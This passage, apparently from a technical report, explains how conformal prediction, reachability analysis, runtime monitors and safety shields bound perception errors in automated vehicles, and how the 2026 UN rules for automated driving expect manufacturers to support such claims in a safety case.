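Closed-loop reachability computes all the states a vehicle can reach over time, given its dynamics, its controller and a limit on the perception error. If none of these states is unsafe, the vehicle is safe. Geng and colleagues note that a worst-case limit on the error may require strong assumptions, and that a limit chosen by hand gives no formal guarantee. They therefore estimate the limit with conformal prediction, which takes a high percentile of the errors from past runs as the limit for the next run.

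Guaranteeing a whole drive this way takes a lot of data. Suppose the drive has 100 time steps and all the limits should hold at once with 95% probability. The simplest method divides the permitted 5% chance of failure equally, leaving 0.05% for each step. This takes at least 1,999 recorded runs, and with that many, the limit at each step is the largest error recorded at that step. One very poor estimate therefore makes the limit loose for every later drive. The set of reachable states also grows with each step.

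Geng and colleagues tighten the limits by making them depend on the vehicle's state. Camera images may blur at high speed, and lidar rays reflect badly at certain angles, so a single limit for all states would be too loose for most of them. They tested the method on a simulated car climbing a hill and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar. In both cases, the reachable sets were much smaller than with limits that depend only on time. The guarantee still assumes that the starting positions and perception errors follow the same distribution as in the recorded runs. That assumption would not hold if someone put a sticker on a sign.

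Researchers have also applied conformal methods to data from real roads. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, describe a method that returns sets of possible labels for road users, their locations and their actions. It removes combinations that make no sense, which shrinks the sets by up to 80% while they still contain the true label at the guaranteed rate. Manas and colleagues still consider detailed simulation and tests on real roads essential.

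### Monitoring while the vehicle drives

The assumptions behind a bound can fail during a journey, so the vehicle has to check them as it drives. It can't directly measure the total error in the two-sensor contract, but if both sensors face the same flat wall, the difference between their readings is never larger than that error. A difference of 2.5 metres therefore proves that the sensors have broken the contract. Matching readings don't prove that the sensors have kept it, because rain may shift both by the same amount.

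A monitor can also look ahead. *Case Study* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a simulated robot steered by a network with two layers of 64 ReLUs. Every 0.2 seconds, the monitor checked whether the robot could reach an obstacle within the next few steps. If the monitor could not rule out a collision, it switched the robot to a simpler controller that steers around obstacles. The switching worked with one obstacle and with several. Looking three times as far ahead raised the share of time under the backup controller from 27% to 32%, because the reachable sets grew and triggered more alarms.

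The robot's top speed is 0.22 metres per second, so it moves about 4 centimetres between checks. A car at 20 metres per second would move 4 metres in the same time. Yang and colleagues assume that the backup controller is always safe, and their network receives the robot's position, not a camera image.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines monitoring with conformal prediction. In its case study, an aircraft uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. The perception network returns a set of possible positions, and a shield permits only actions that are safe for all of them. The aircraft was less likely to reach an unsafe state with this shield than with shields that assume perfect perception.

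Sometimes no action is safe for every position in the set. An aircraft on a taxiway can then stop or return control to the pilot, but a driverless car on a motorway may have neither option.

Small risks also add up over many decisions. Scarbro and colleagues prove that if perception is perfect and every permitted action has a risk of at most λ, the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, provided the vehicle starts in a safe state and always has a permitted action. With λ = 0.001, this limit reaches 63% after 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds at ten decisions per second. Keeping it near 0.1% over the same period requires a λ of about one in a million. With imperfect perception, the shield's guarantee covers only the next action and assumes perfect perception afterwards.

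### The United Nations rules of 2026

In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum added identical requirements to two treaties with different members. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports a unanimous vote under a 1958 agreement, whose 62 parties recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United States, China and Canada were among 13 countries that voted to add the rules to a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition.

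At the start of December 2026, the regulation under the 1958 agreement was not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July gives the parties six months to object. The regulation will be adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties, at least 13 of the 62, object. Under the 1998 agreement, each country decides through its own process which parts to incorporate, according to the US road safety regulator's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (NHTSA, 2026).

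The rules require manufacturers to submit a safety case, run an audited safety management system and monitor their vehicles in service. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) record that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the draft global regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements and requires no specific technology. A maximum resilience of 2.30 metres would therefore not determine whether a vehicle passes, and the manufacturer would have to explain why it is enough for its sensors and roads.

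Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* describes the required safety case as a set of claims, arguments and evidence. The table shows how the two-sensor example might fit this form.

| Claim | Possible evidence | What could invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| The total sensor error stays below 2.30 metres | Measurements in dry and wet weather, comparison of the two readings | Dirt, or rain that affects both sensors alike |
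| Errors of that size do not change a decision with a lead of 2.30 | Exact bound with k = 1 | Retraining or quantising the network |
| The network brakes if either distance is below 10 metres | A separate proof, which this network would fail | An obstacle that neither sensor detects |
| The car stops in time once it brakes | Closed-loop analysis and track tests | Worn tyres or an icy road |

The bound supports only the claim in the second row. It is the strongest evidence in the table because it covers every permitted input, but the other three claims need their own evidence.

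The rules also require manufacturers to show that their test methods are credible. European Union rules include criteria for judging results from virtual toolchains, the software manufacturers use to simulate vehicle tests. A verifier is also software, and an authority can't confirm its proofs by driving the car. A proof certificate would make those proofs easier to accept.

A document on AI in vehicle safety systems, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained network as a new version that needs renewed verification, validation and assessment. This also applies to a network retrained on the solver's counterexamples. The manufacturer can limit the extra work with a sensor contract. If the new network's maximum resilience is still at least 2.30 metres at the same α, the existing measurements of sensor error remain valid, and only the claims about the network and the car's behaviour need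 new evidence.
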